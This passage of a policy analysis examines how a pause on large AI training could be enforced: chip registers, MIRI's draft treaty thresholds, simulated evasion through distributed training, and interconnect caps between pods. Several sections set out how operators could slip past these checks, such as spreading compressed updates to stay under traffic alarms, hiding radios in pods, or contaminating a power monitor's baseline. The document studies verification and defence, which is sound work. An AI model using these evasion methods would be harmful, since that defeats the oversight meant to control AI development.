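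For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett. However, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular sites, though it looked only for the largest sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further investigation would account for much of the rest and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as DeepSeek's could complete 27 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

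Outsiders can find sites above a certain size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 NVIDIA H100s) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100, nothing outside the building is distinctive.

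Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection becomes unreliable for data centres below around 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence for that number is thin and comes largely from one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape notice.

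Electricity records have the same problem of scale. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and inspectors could visit all of them. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

Once inspectors find a site, they also have to establish whether its chips are being used for training or inference, since both run on the same chips. A reader of *Is a pause enforceable?* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that this gets harder if inference stays legal, because a building full of busy chips would then not be suspicious. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures for their training runs, with no independent way to check them. Ansari also rated 20 hardware mechanisms that could help, and the ones a treaty would need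 most are the least developed. For example, meters inside the chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

As a last resort, inspectors can switch the chips off and monitor them to make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, and it probably is, but it also prevents the chips from doing any useful work.

### A draft treaty with very low limits

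The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Rahman also work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far better than humans at every mental task until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it.

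The draft limits training by total computation:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present and approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train freely.
- For models that existed before the treaty, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

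Training DeepSeek-V3, now two years old, took more than three times the banned amount of computation. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because nobody can say in advance how much computation produces a dangerous model and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms.

To enforce these limits, the draft requires owners to register every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together on the same job. Owners may keep their chips, but they must house them in declared sites that inspectors can reach quickly, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. They have 120 days to register and move them. Each country must then update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. Broken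 chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

Under the draft, inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. This is probably the easiest part to carry out, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and three companies produce nearly all the high-speed memory.

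Other proposals are far more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and one that bans it above 10²⁵. The first two would also require a licence for groups of chips above thresholds equivalent to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because almost no private individual owns that many. The newer B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a single standard server with eight B200s counts as about 18 H100s and would have to be registered. Every participant in the Covenant-72B run had at least one such server.

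### Finding the small groups

The table combines the treaty's timetable with the detection estimates. The training times assume that chips run at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What outsiders can see | When the plan expects to have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A huge site with its own power lines | Day 1 |
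| 10,000 | 28 hours | Large cooling equipment | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Ordinary commercial cooling | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Nothing distinctive | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

The bottom row doesn't fit the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to find and move every group above the limit. The more detailed plan in the appendix allows two years for groups of 16 to 100 chips. According to notes on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, which publishes a version of the treaty, finding 100,000 chips would be easy, finding 10,000 would probably be easy, it is unclear how hard finding 1,000 would be, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

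Satellites are no help in finding small groups of chips, so under the plan authorities would compare what owners declare with the sales records of chip makers and server companies, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and pay owners to hand over their chips. This can work within a country whose government wants it to, but it gives other countries much less assurance, because that government could keep a few sites off the register.

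Scher and colleagues reject a simpler plan, which is to track only new chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. The danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips. Making new chips wouldn't reduce that number, even though the old chips would soon be a small share of the world's computing power.

### Is 16 far too low?

One objection is that nobody could train a dangerous model on 16 chips. At the speeds in the table, 16 H100s would need about 200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, they would need 20 years. A limit of 64 or 100 chips would spare many universities and small companies, and inspectors would have far fewer sites to look for.

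The limit on each group is low partly because the treaty tries to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100 chips can complete in four months. The more important reason is that developers can combine groups. The limit restrains training only if a developer can't use many groups for one run, and with a higher limit, the developer would need fewer groups.

The draft treaty forbids such combinations, since chips that work together on one job count as one group wherever they are. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". If inspectors found one small group, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger one. The 25 Gbit/s criterion wouldn't show whether it was, either. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because hardly any home has a connection that fast, at a time when most people thought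 home connections were useless for training large models.

### What evasion would cost

Rahman built a simulator to find out how much a developer could train while keeping every group of chips below the treaty's limit. It assumes that:

- no group exceeds 16 H100-equivalents;
- the groups are connected at 100 Mbit/s, with a delay of a tenth of a second;
- the run lasts at most about two years.

The time limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth doing. If chips, algorithms and budgets all improve quickly, a developer who starts later with better ones will overtake a developer who started early. The longest sensible run, in years, is:

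longest run = 1 ÷ (growth of chips + growth of algorithms + growth of spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Chips currently give 1.37 times as much arithmetic per dollar each year, algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, and spending on training grows 3.5-fold. These factors give rates of 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and a limit of 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow this growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which would raise the limit to 740 days, or about 24 months. A treaty that slowed AI down would therefore also make long, secret runs more worthwhile.

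The simulator calculates effective computation by counting the arithmetic that the chips perform and deducting the losses from low-communication training, plus those from pipeline parallelism if one copy of the model spans several groups. It then deducts the loss from training a model that is too small because each group has little memory. The result, called quality-adjusted computation, is the amount that a single cluster would need to train an equally good model. With 34 groups, quality-adjusted computation is only 23% of the arithmetic performed.

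| Effective computation (FLOP) | Groups of chips | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (treaty ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (as for DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

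The costs are for buying the hardware and leave out buildings, electricity and staff.

The right-hand column matters more than the left. The largest run's nominal computation passes California's threshold, but its quality-adjusted figure only equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. From the 10²⁵ run to the 10²⁶ run, the cost rises 124-fold, while the quality-adjusted computation rises only about threefold.

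Training on a single cluster would be much cheaper. Rahman estimates that distributing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP roughly triples its cost, so the same run on one cluster would need about $10 million of hardware. At that rate, a single-cluster run as good as the $3.8 billion distributed one would need about $20 million.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls these costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive". That is fair for the cheaper runs, since two groups of chips are enough to break the treaty's ban and cost less than many houses in San Francisco. It is less convincing for the largest, because anyone with $3.8 billion to spend would presumably want more than a model comparable to GPT-4, even if today's algorithms would make it considerably better than the original. Rahman concludes that such runs could match current frontier models, which is more than the quality-adjusted figures support. The simulated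 runs also stop at 10²⁶ FLOP, below the 10²⁷ at which two of the other proposals would ban training.

### How far to trust the simulation

Rahman extrapolated the results for large runs from much smaller experiments, to up to 250 times as many copies and models 10 to 300 times as large. Rahman says the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, and Covenant-72B did perform better than some of the simulator's original assumptions. But when a model spans several groups, the results depend heavily on how much harm compression does. With 2,000 groups, cautious estimates of that harm reduce the quality-adjusted computation by 49%.

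Other assumptions favour the developer. The simulation has all groups finish each round of work at the same moment. Real machines don't, but this matters little because software can cope with stragglers. The simulation also assumes an unlimited supply of good training text. Rahman estimates that the largest runs need tens of trillions of tokens, but the model size and training ratio given for the 10²⁶ run imply about 200 trillion, more than ten times what DeepSeek-V3 used. A developer without that much text would have to repeat it, and the model would be worse than the table suggests.

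The assumption that a run could continue undisturbed for two years is also generous, because the risk of being caught grows with every month of operation. Rahman finds that even six-month runs would exceed the legal thresholds, though they would produce poorer models.

None of this makes the treaty's lowest limit effective. The run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only two copies of the model, and experiments with two copies have shown little or no loss of quality. The $1.6 million estimate is therefore the most reliable in the table, and the $3.8 billion estimate is the least reliable.

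### Rahman's remedies

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested most of these measures against a distributed training run.

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
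| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Rahman rejects both measures that act on internet connections. Each group in the 10²⁵ FLOP run would need less than 40 Mbit/s, while the average American connection uploads at 57 Mbit/s and downloads at 310 Mbit/s. A cap low enough to hinder such a run would also severely restrict ordinary internet use.

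A chip register records who owns each chip and when it is sold, moved or scrapped. It works well against distributed training because splitting a run wastes so much computation that the developer needs more chips than an honest competitor would, and has to falsify an entry for each one. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would take up to 75,000 H100-equivalents.

That many chips may already be missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register started today would miss chips whose owners have reasons not to report them. Barnett expects chips to be very hard to gather again once they have scattered. He therefore wants governments to start tracking them now,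 before deciding whether to restrict AI at all, and to steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it.

**Location checks** would show whether a chip is where it is registered. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 km, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through ordinary fibre. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's position.

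Location checks based on network delay are a good way to detect that a chip sold to Malaysia is in China. They are much less useful for finding small groups of chips within a country, because each millisecond of unexplained delay adds at least 100 km of uncertainty. Rahman expects location checks to lead authorities to each group, but authorities would need a register of addresses and someone to visit them. Chips that stopped responding to the checks would at least be a warning sign.

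The method works to some extent on existing hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s. But chips already in use would need new software, which an owner with something to hide can decline to install. Barnett argues that new chips should run only if they regularly prove their location, because a check that the owner can turn off provides little evidence.

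In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips and require manufacturers to report signs of smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it, according to New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*. The bill targets exports and would not create a register of groups of chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the checks would give attackers a new way into the chips. Supporters respond in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out reading it as requiring kill switches or chips that stop working outside an approved area. This makes the bill easier to accept, but it also means the law wouldn't require what Barnett considers essential.

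Laws and proposals have so far defined groups of chips by arithmetic speed. But memory limits the size of the model a group can train, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman would therefore also require registration of any group with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would cut the largest model that an unregistered group could train from 240 billion to 91 billion parameters. A developer would then need about five times as many unregistered groups to train a model of the same quality.

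MIRI has adopted the change and says that it closes the loophole and nearly doubles the cost of evasion. But Rahman's paper estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, from $31 million to about $46 million, and says that evasion would remain possible. A serious developer would hardly notice the extra money, but having to staff five times as many sites and keep them secret is a bigger obstacle.

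**Rewards for whistleblowers.** Every group of chips needs people to buy, install and repair it, and any of them might report it. If each group involves one outsider with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting what they see, the chance of at least one report is 99% with 4,706 groups, 3% with 34 and 0.2% with two. The real probabilities are unknown, but this pattern is why whistleblowers are a much better defence against large distributed runs than against small ones.

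The US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, is a well-tried model for rewarding informants. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Rahman favours a similar programme for illegal training runs. Such a programme would help least against governments, which can choose discreet staff and punish those who talk.

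**Inspections.** In a challenge inspection, inspectors arrive at a suspected site at short notice. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 nuclear inspections a year from 2011 to 2022. That would be far too few to check thousands of sites at random, but evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the others, so one good tip could expose a whole training run. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because modern training software can continue after losing some of them.

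The remedies Rahman recommends work best together and against training runs with hundreds or thousands of groups. But the treaty's ban starts at runs that need only two groups and 32 H100s, and the world has more than 20 million AI chips. No register is accurate enough to guarantee that nobody has 32 chips unaccounted for.

### Does this lead to control of all computing?

Sceptics argue that a government that starts registering chips can't stop at large data centres. If small groups of chips can be combined, it has to register those too, and if training needs less computation every year, it has to register even smaller groups. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. If it had to fall threefold each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years and ordinary home computers soon after.

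Supporters of the approach largely accept this reasoning. Scher and colleagues write that they don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. Barnett says that governing AI through chips would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A commenter on the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that decentralised training weakens nearly every form of AI regulation that a government could enforce against unwilling people, because nearly all of them depend on chips.

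To stop algorithms from improving, the treaty would ban research that makes AI more capable in general. It would also ban research that would weaken its enforcement, such as work on distributed training. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. But the ban addresses the worry about controlling all computers by controlling a field of science instead. Barnett points out that it would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

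A less ambitious register would avoid most of these intrusions. It could cover only groups of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding, and leave out universities, small companies and home users. Governments would learn where the leading companies train their models, since those companies have little reason to accept the drawbacks of splitting a run into small pieces. But much larger runs could go undetected. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, a group just below the threshold could complete a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months at a single unregistered site, slightly more than the quality-adjusted computation of Rahman's $3.8 billion run.

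## Capping the links between groups of chips

A register records where chips are, but their owners could still use them for a banned training run. An interconnect cap, an enforced limit on the data that may pass between pods, would restrict what the registered chips can do. Serving users moves text in and out of a pod, while data parallelism moves gradients as large as the model between pods. A cap set between those two amounts would let a data centre answer users' questions but not train a large model. Inspectors could check the cap without seeing the company's code, data or models.

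### From fixed sets to existing data centres

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". A manufacturer would build chips into a pod with fast links inside it and very little bandwidth to the outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hardware could enforce this limit. Each chip would connect only to the others in its pod. The chips would test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any.

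O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator could then raise or lower the number of chips each chip may connect to. This would let a government license some companies for large training runs, but attackers could try to forge the instruction that raises the limit.

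Fixed sets are hard to maintain because chips in large clusters fail often, and a pod that rejects all new chips can't accept replacements. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to update a pod's list of chips securely. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal, would let American companies sell advanced chips abroad in fixed sets with restricted bandwidth, and would require exporters to report regularly on whether the chips still comply.

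Fixed sets would not cover the millions of chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes putting the limit on the network equipment between pods instead of on the chips. The equipment would have a physical switch with two positions, one for about 1 Mbit/s and one for a normal speed such as 400 Gbit/s. Security cameras and random inspections would show which position the switch was in and whether anyone had added cables. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years.

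A limit that depends on network equipment is easy to install but also easy to remove. A government that left a treaty could replace the equipment and have a normal training cluster again, whereas a fixed set of chips would keep its limit until someone defeated the protection in the chips.

### The numbers for one model

Scher and Thiergart's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. For most of its pretraining, each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s, so they assume pods of 128 chips. They then compare what a pod would send and receive in training and in inference:

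- At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 810 GB. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive about 131 GB/s.
- The model knows about 128,000 different tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. In Meta's tests, 16 chips read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. At that rate, 128 chips would read 40,000, which takes 85 kB/s.
- Writing answers is slower, and would take about 17 kB/s.

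Ordinary data parallelism therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Low-communication training closes much of this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange their changes every 100 steps instead of every step and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce the traffic by a factor of 10,000. Their cap of 1 Mbit/s is slightly more than inference needs and about a hundredth of what this kind of training needs.

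| Traffic of one pod, each way | In bytes | In bits | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 131 GB/s | 1,050 Gbit/s | 1,050,000 |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | 105 Mbit/s | 105 |
| **Proposed cap** | 125 kB/s | 1 Mbit/s | 1 |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 kB/s | 0.68 Mbit/s | 0.7 |
| Inference, writing answers | 17 kB/s | 0.14 Mbit/s | 0.1 |

A developer might try pipeline parallelism instead, because the intermediate results for a token are much smaller than a gradient. Scher and Thiergart imagine a company that claims to run inference on 128 pods but is training one very deep model, with some of its layers in each pod. They assume the model passes 5,000 16-bit numbers per token between layers, less than a third of the 16,384 that Llama uses. A 1 Mbit/s link would then carry only 12.5 tokens per second, compared with the 2.6 million per second that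 Meta's cluster processed when training Llama.

Compressing the intermediate results 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second. That much compression is realistic, since Pluralis-8B reduced its traffic between stages by about as much. But in three months, the model would train on only about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used for DeepSeek-V3, so the cap works well against pipelines.

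### How large the gap really is

The cap is less certain to stop data parallelism. Low-communication training would be 100 times slower under the cap only if the pods exchanged updates every 100 steps, and a sensible developer would let them train alone for longer. With 150-fold compression, about what the Covenant-72B run achieved, one pod's changes to the Llama model come to 5.4 GB, which takes 12 hours to send at 1 Mbit/s. The pod would complete about 7,000 training steps in that time.

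Most published experiments stop at around 1,000 steps between exchanges, so nobody knows how well a model would learn with 7,000. Rahman's formula implies that an interval that long would waste only about a fifth of the computation. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the formula, and averaging the work of many pods would waste more. Still, a verifier can't rely on a 100-fold slowdown.

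Newer hardware also narrows the gap between the bandwidth needed to run a model and to train one, because faster chips process more text. MIRI estimates that each chip in a 72-chip pod can handle up to about 10,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3. At 2 bytes per token, the pod needs up to about 12 Mbit/s. Training a model of that size would take about 14 Mbit/s on average with an exchange every 500 steps and 150-fold compression. If those methods work together at that scale, a cap that allows raw text at full speed would barely slow training. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it unlikely that better training methods would close the gap.

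Compressing the text would again widen the gap between the bandwidth needed to serve users and the bandwidth needed for training. At the 1.5 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues achieved, the 72-chip pod would need only 1.1 Mbit/s, a thirteenth of what the training run needs. The 128-chip pod in the Llama example would need 0.06 Mbit/s, and under a cap that low, one exchange of compressed changes would take more than eight days. But this compression requires a language model at both ends of the link, which makes serving users more expensive.

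Smaller pods would help too, because training needs far more memory than inference. Training Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bytes per parameter takes 6.5 TB, or at least 81 H100s, while running it at 2 bytes per parameter takes 11 H100s. A pod of 64 chips could therefore serve the model but would struggle to train it, unless the developer moved some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips partly because inference is more efficient in larger pods, so smaller pods would make inference more expensive.

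They also mention using very small pods to limit inference. A pod of four H100s could not efficiently run a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, so its owner could show that the pod was serving only smaller models.

### Loading a model

Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days at 1 Mbit/s, so Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to the fast position occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. At 400 Gbit/s, the model loads in 16 seconds.

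The same 16 seconds would be enough to exchange a full set of changes without compression. A developer could let the pods train separately for 48 hours, or about 28,000 steps, and combine their work whenever the switch opened. Limiting the high-speed link to inward transfers would not prevent this. The pods could send out their compressed changes through the slow link, which takes 12 hours, and receive the averaged model at the next opening.

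MIRI suggests a better solution: the operator first puts the model on a server that the verifier trusts, and the server checks that the model is allowed before passing it to the pod. As long as the verifier controls what enters the pods and every pod receives the same approved file each time, the operator cannot return an averaged model at high speed. Companies replace their public models no more than once every few months, so the verifier would rarely have to approve a new one.

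### Serving real customers

When a chatbot streams its answer, it typically sends each token in a package of about 250 bytes that names the model, the time and the conversation. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) estimates that a unit of 256 chips running DeepSeek's model would write about 385,000 tokens per second, which comes to 0.77 Gbit/s with this packaging. A unit of 128 chips would need about 385 Mbit/s, far more than the 105 Mbit/s for low-communication training in the Llama example. The operator would have to send bare tokens across the capped link and add the packaging on the other side. That is a simple change, but even the bare tokens from 128 chips would take 3.3 Mbit/s, more than three times the proposed cap, so a single cap can't suit every model.

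Pod size raises a similar difficulty. DeepSeek served its model with groups of 32 chips that processed prompts and groups of 144 that generated answers. The first group has to send the second its stored intermediate results, called the key-value cache, which are much larger than the text. Both groups would therefore have to be in the same pod, which would need at least 176 chips. Operators limited to smaller pods could rearrange the work, but they would probably lose some efficiency.

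The cap also limits what chips can be used for. AI companies use many of their chips for research experiments, some of which need several pods. Weather simulations and other scientific programs may also exchange a lot of data between pods. A company that wanted to do such work would need uncapped pods under closer supervision, and could no longer move its chips freely between research and serving customers.

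### The prototypes of 2026

Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin tested the idea on real chips in a project that MIRI published in July 2026. They used two servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s link. The prover is the company that must show it follows the rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. Software on the prover's servers counted the data passing between them and sent the totals to a database that the verifier could read.

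| Job | Traffic between the servers, in bytes |
|---|---|
| Training with an exchange at every step | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps | Almost none, with peaks of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Up to 700 kB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |

Generating short videos produced less traffic than generating images, because each clip took so long to compute. The training jobs used small models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

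Sarbakysh and Moskvin set two alarms, one for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. DiLoCo reduced a training run's total traffic from over 10 TB to roughly 100 GB, but its regular bursts still set off an alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also concluded that an enforced limit of 1 MB/s would stop ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time.

The DiLoCo test was easy for the verifier because the copies exchanged their changes uncompressed and all at once. With 150-fold compression, the whole run would have produced about 0.7 GB, less than the alarm's limit for a single hour. If the copies had also spread the transfers out, as Streaming DiLoCo does, neither alarm would have gone off. Training a larger model is only slightly harder to hide. At the intervals and compression discussed above, a 671-billion-parameter model would need about 1.8 MB/s, and exchanging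 changes every 2,000 steps instead of every 500 would bring that below both thresholds.

The image results also depend on the small scale, since the servers produced only one image every two seconds. A 128-chip pod working at the same rate per chip would produce 32 times as much traffic as these four chips, or up to 180 Mbit/s, which is more than low-communication training needs in the Llama example. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most pods for text and watching the others more closely. They also suggest limiting only what leaves a pod, so that users could still send it pictures and receive text. Leaving incoming traffic unlimited would weaken the cap, since averaged changes could then enter at full speed.

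### Meters that the operator controls

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own meter "trivially spoofable" because it is software running on machines the prover controls. The meter took a reading only every 15 seconds and covered only the main network connection and the links inside each server. It missed any other network cards and the separate network that administrators use.

It is cheap and simple enough that engineers could install it in a few weeks without buying equipment. It records how much data moves but not what the data contains. A company could use it voluntarily to support a public promise, and a regulator could later demand something stronger. Rival governments could not rely on it as evidence unless it were protected against tampering.

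A cap enforced by separate hardware is much harder to cheat, because the hardware blocks excess data instead of relying on an honest report. According to MIRI, the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype of this kind in 2026. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own programmable processors, to limit the bandwidth of each tray (a drawer in a rack that holds several chips). The verifier would still have to make sure that these cards run the approved software and that no other cable leaves the tray.

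Hidden connections are the main remaining weakness. A 5G phone can transmit about 500 Mbit/s, nearly five times what low-communication training needs in the Llama example, so a small radio inside a pod could defeat the cap. Scher and Thiergart propose putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips can also bypass their usual links by sending data through the server's main processor. If the limits were built into the chips, an attacker might need to tamper with only a few chips, which could then pass averaged gradients between pods for the rest.

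Inspectors can deal with these problems by tracing cables, opening equipment and watching it with cameras. Protection against false reports is therefore mostly physical, and it is limited by how much access the prover allows.

### Training inside one pod

A cap on the links between pods has no effect on a run that fits inside a single pod. At the speed Meta achieved, a pod of 128 H100s can perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three months, nearly as much as the Covenant-72B run used. The pod would need about two years to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute and 24 years to match Llama 3.1 405B's. This hardly matters if the aim is to prevent runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it matters a great deal for MIRI's draft treaty, which bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because the pod could reach that limit in under eight months.

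Larger pods make the problem worse. nacicankaya notes that Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips and that a whole frontier training run could fit inside one. Even at the speed of DeepSeek's older chips, 9,000 chips could complete 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. Google's pods would need internal caps that divided them into much smaller groups. These caps are harder to arrange because copper cables and specialised equipment carry much of the traffic inside pods.

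Sensors on the power supply might detect training inside a pod. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle, processed prompts or generated answers. A program learned these patterns and raised an alarm whenever the current differed from them. The program needed no recordings of AI training, and the chip's operator couldn't falsify the probe's readings through software.

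Kimpson then hid training in short bursts between periods of inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an operator could sabotage the monitor while the verifier was recording the permitted patterns. When training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the best-disguised training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

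The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so it is far from a system for whole data centres. Each new kind of permitted work would also need its own recordings. For now, the only available response to runs inside a pod is to keep the pods small and add other checks, which solves only part of the problem.

### Reinforcement learning and partial fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to limit with an interconnect cap, because most of the work is inference. Suppose one pod trains Llama 3.1 405B while others generate attempts at problems and send it the text. The training pod can process about 21,000 tokens per second. Receiving text at that rate takes 45 kB/s, which is well within the cap.

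Only the updates to the model are large. Even when compressed, each update would take about 12 hours to send, so the generating pods would use an old version of the model much of the time. This makes the method less effective but doesn't rule it out.

Partial fine-tuning removes most of that obstacle. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If these amount to 0.1% of the model, an update is 810 MB and crosses the capped link in under two hours. Reinforcement learning with LoRA could then continue across many pods at close to its normal pace. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list both methods as weaknesses of the cap and leave open whether a developer could use them to make a model much more capable. This question is at least as important as further work on pretraining, because training after pretraining accounts for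 a growing share of models' capabilities.

Lowering the cap would not help, because the generating pods need about the same bandwidth as pods that serve customers. A current probe would detect nothing unusual in them either, since they really are running inference. The probe might expose the training pod, but two earlier studies that Kimpson cites found LoRA hard to detect when operators mixed it with other work. Detection fell to 43% in one study and as low as 48% in the other, although an additional test in the second study restored it to at least 98%. Kimpson's own experiment did not test LoRA mixed with other work.

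A related problem would arise if companies spent most of their computation generating training text for later models. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cap would then leave the largest part of the work unaffected. A verifier couldn't distinguish this work from ordinary service to users by traffic volume alone, because it would have to know what the chips were generating and why.

### Why the same cap fails on the public internet

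A cap can work in an inspected data centre because the verifier knows where each pod ends, what it is supposed to do and which cables leave it. Most inference pods only have to send text, so a very low limit does little harm. The building also has only a few outgoing fibres, and inspectors can check that there are no others.

An internet provider can't see whether a home or office connection has AI chips at the other end. The same connection carries video calls, backups and games, all of which need more than 1 Mbit/s. A developer could also rent several connections for one group of chips.

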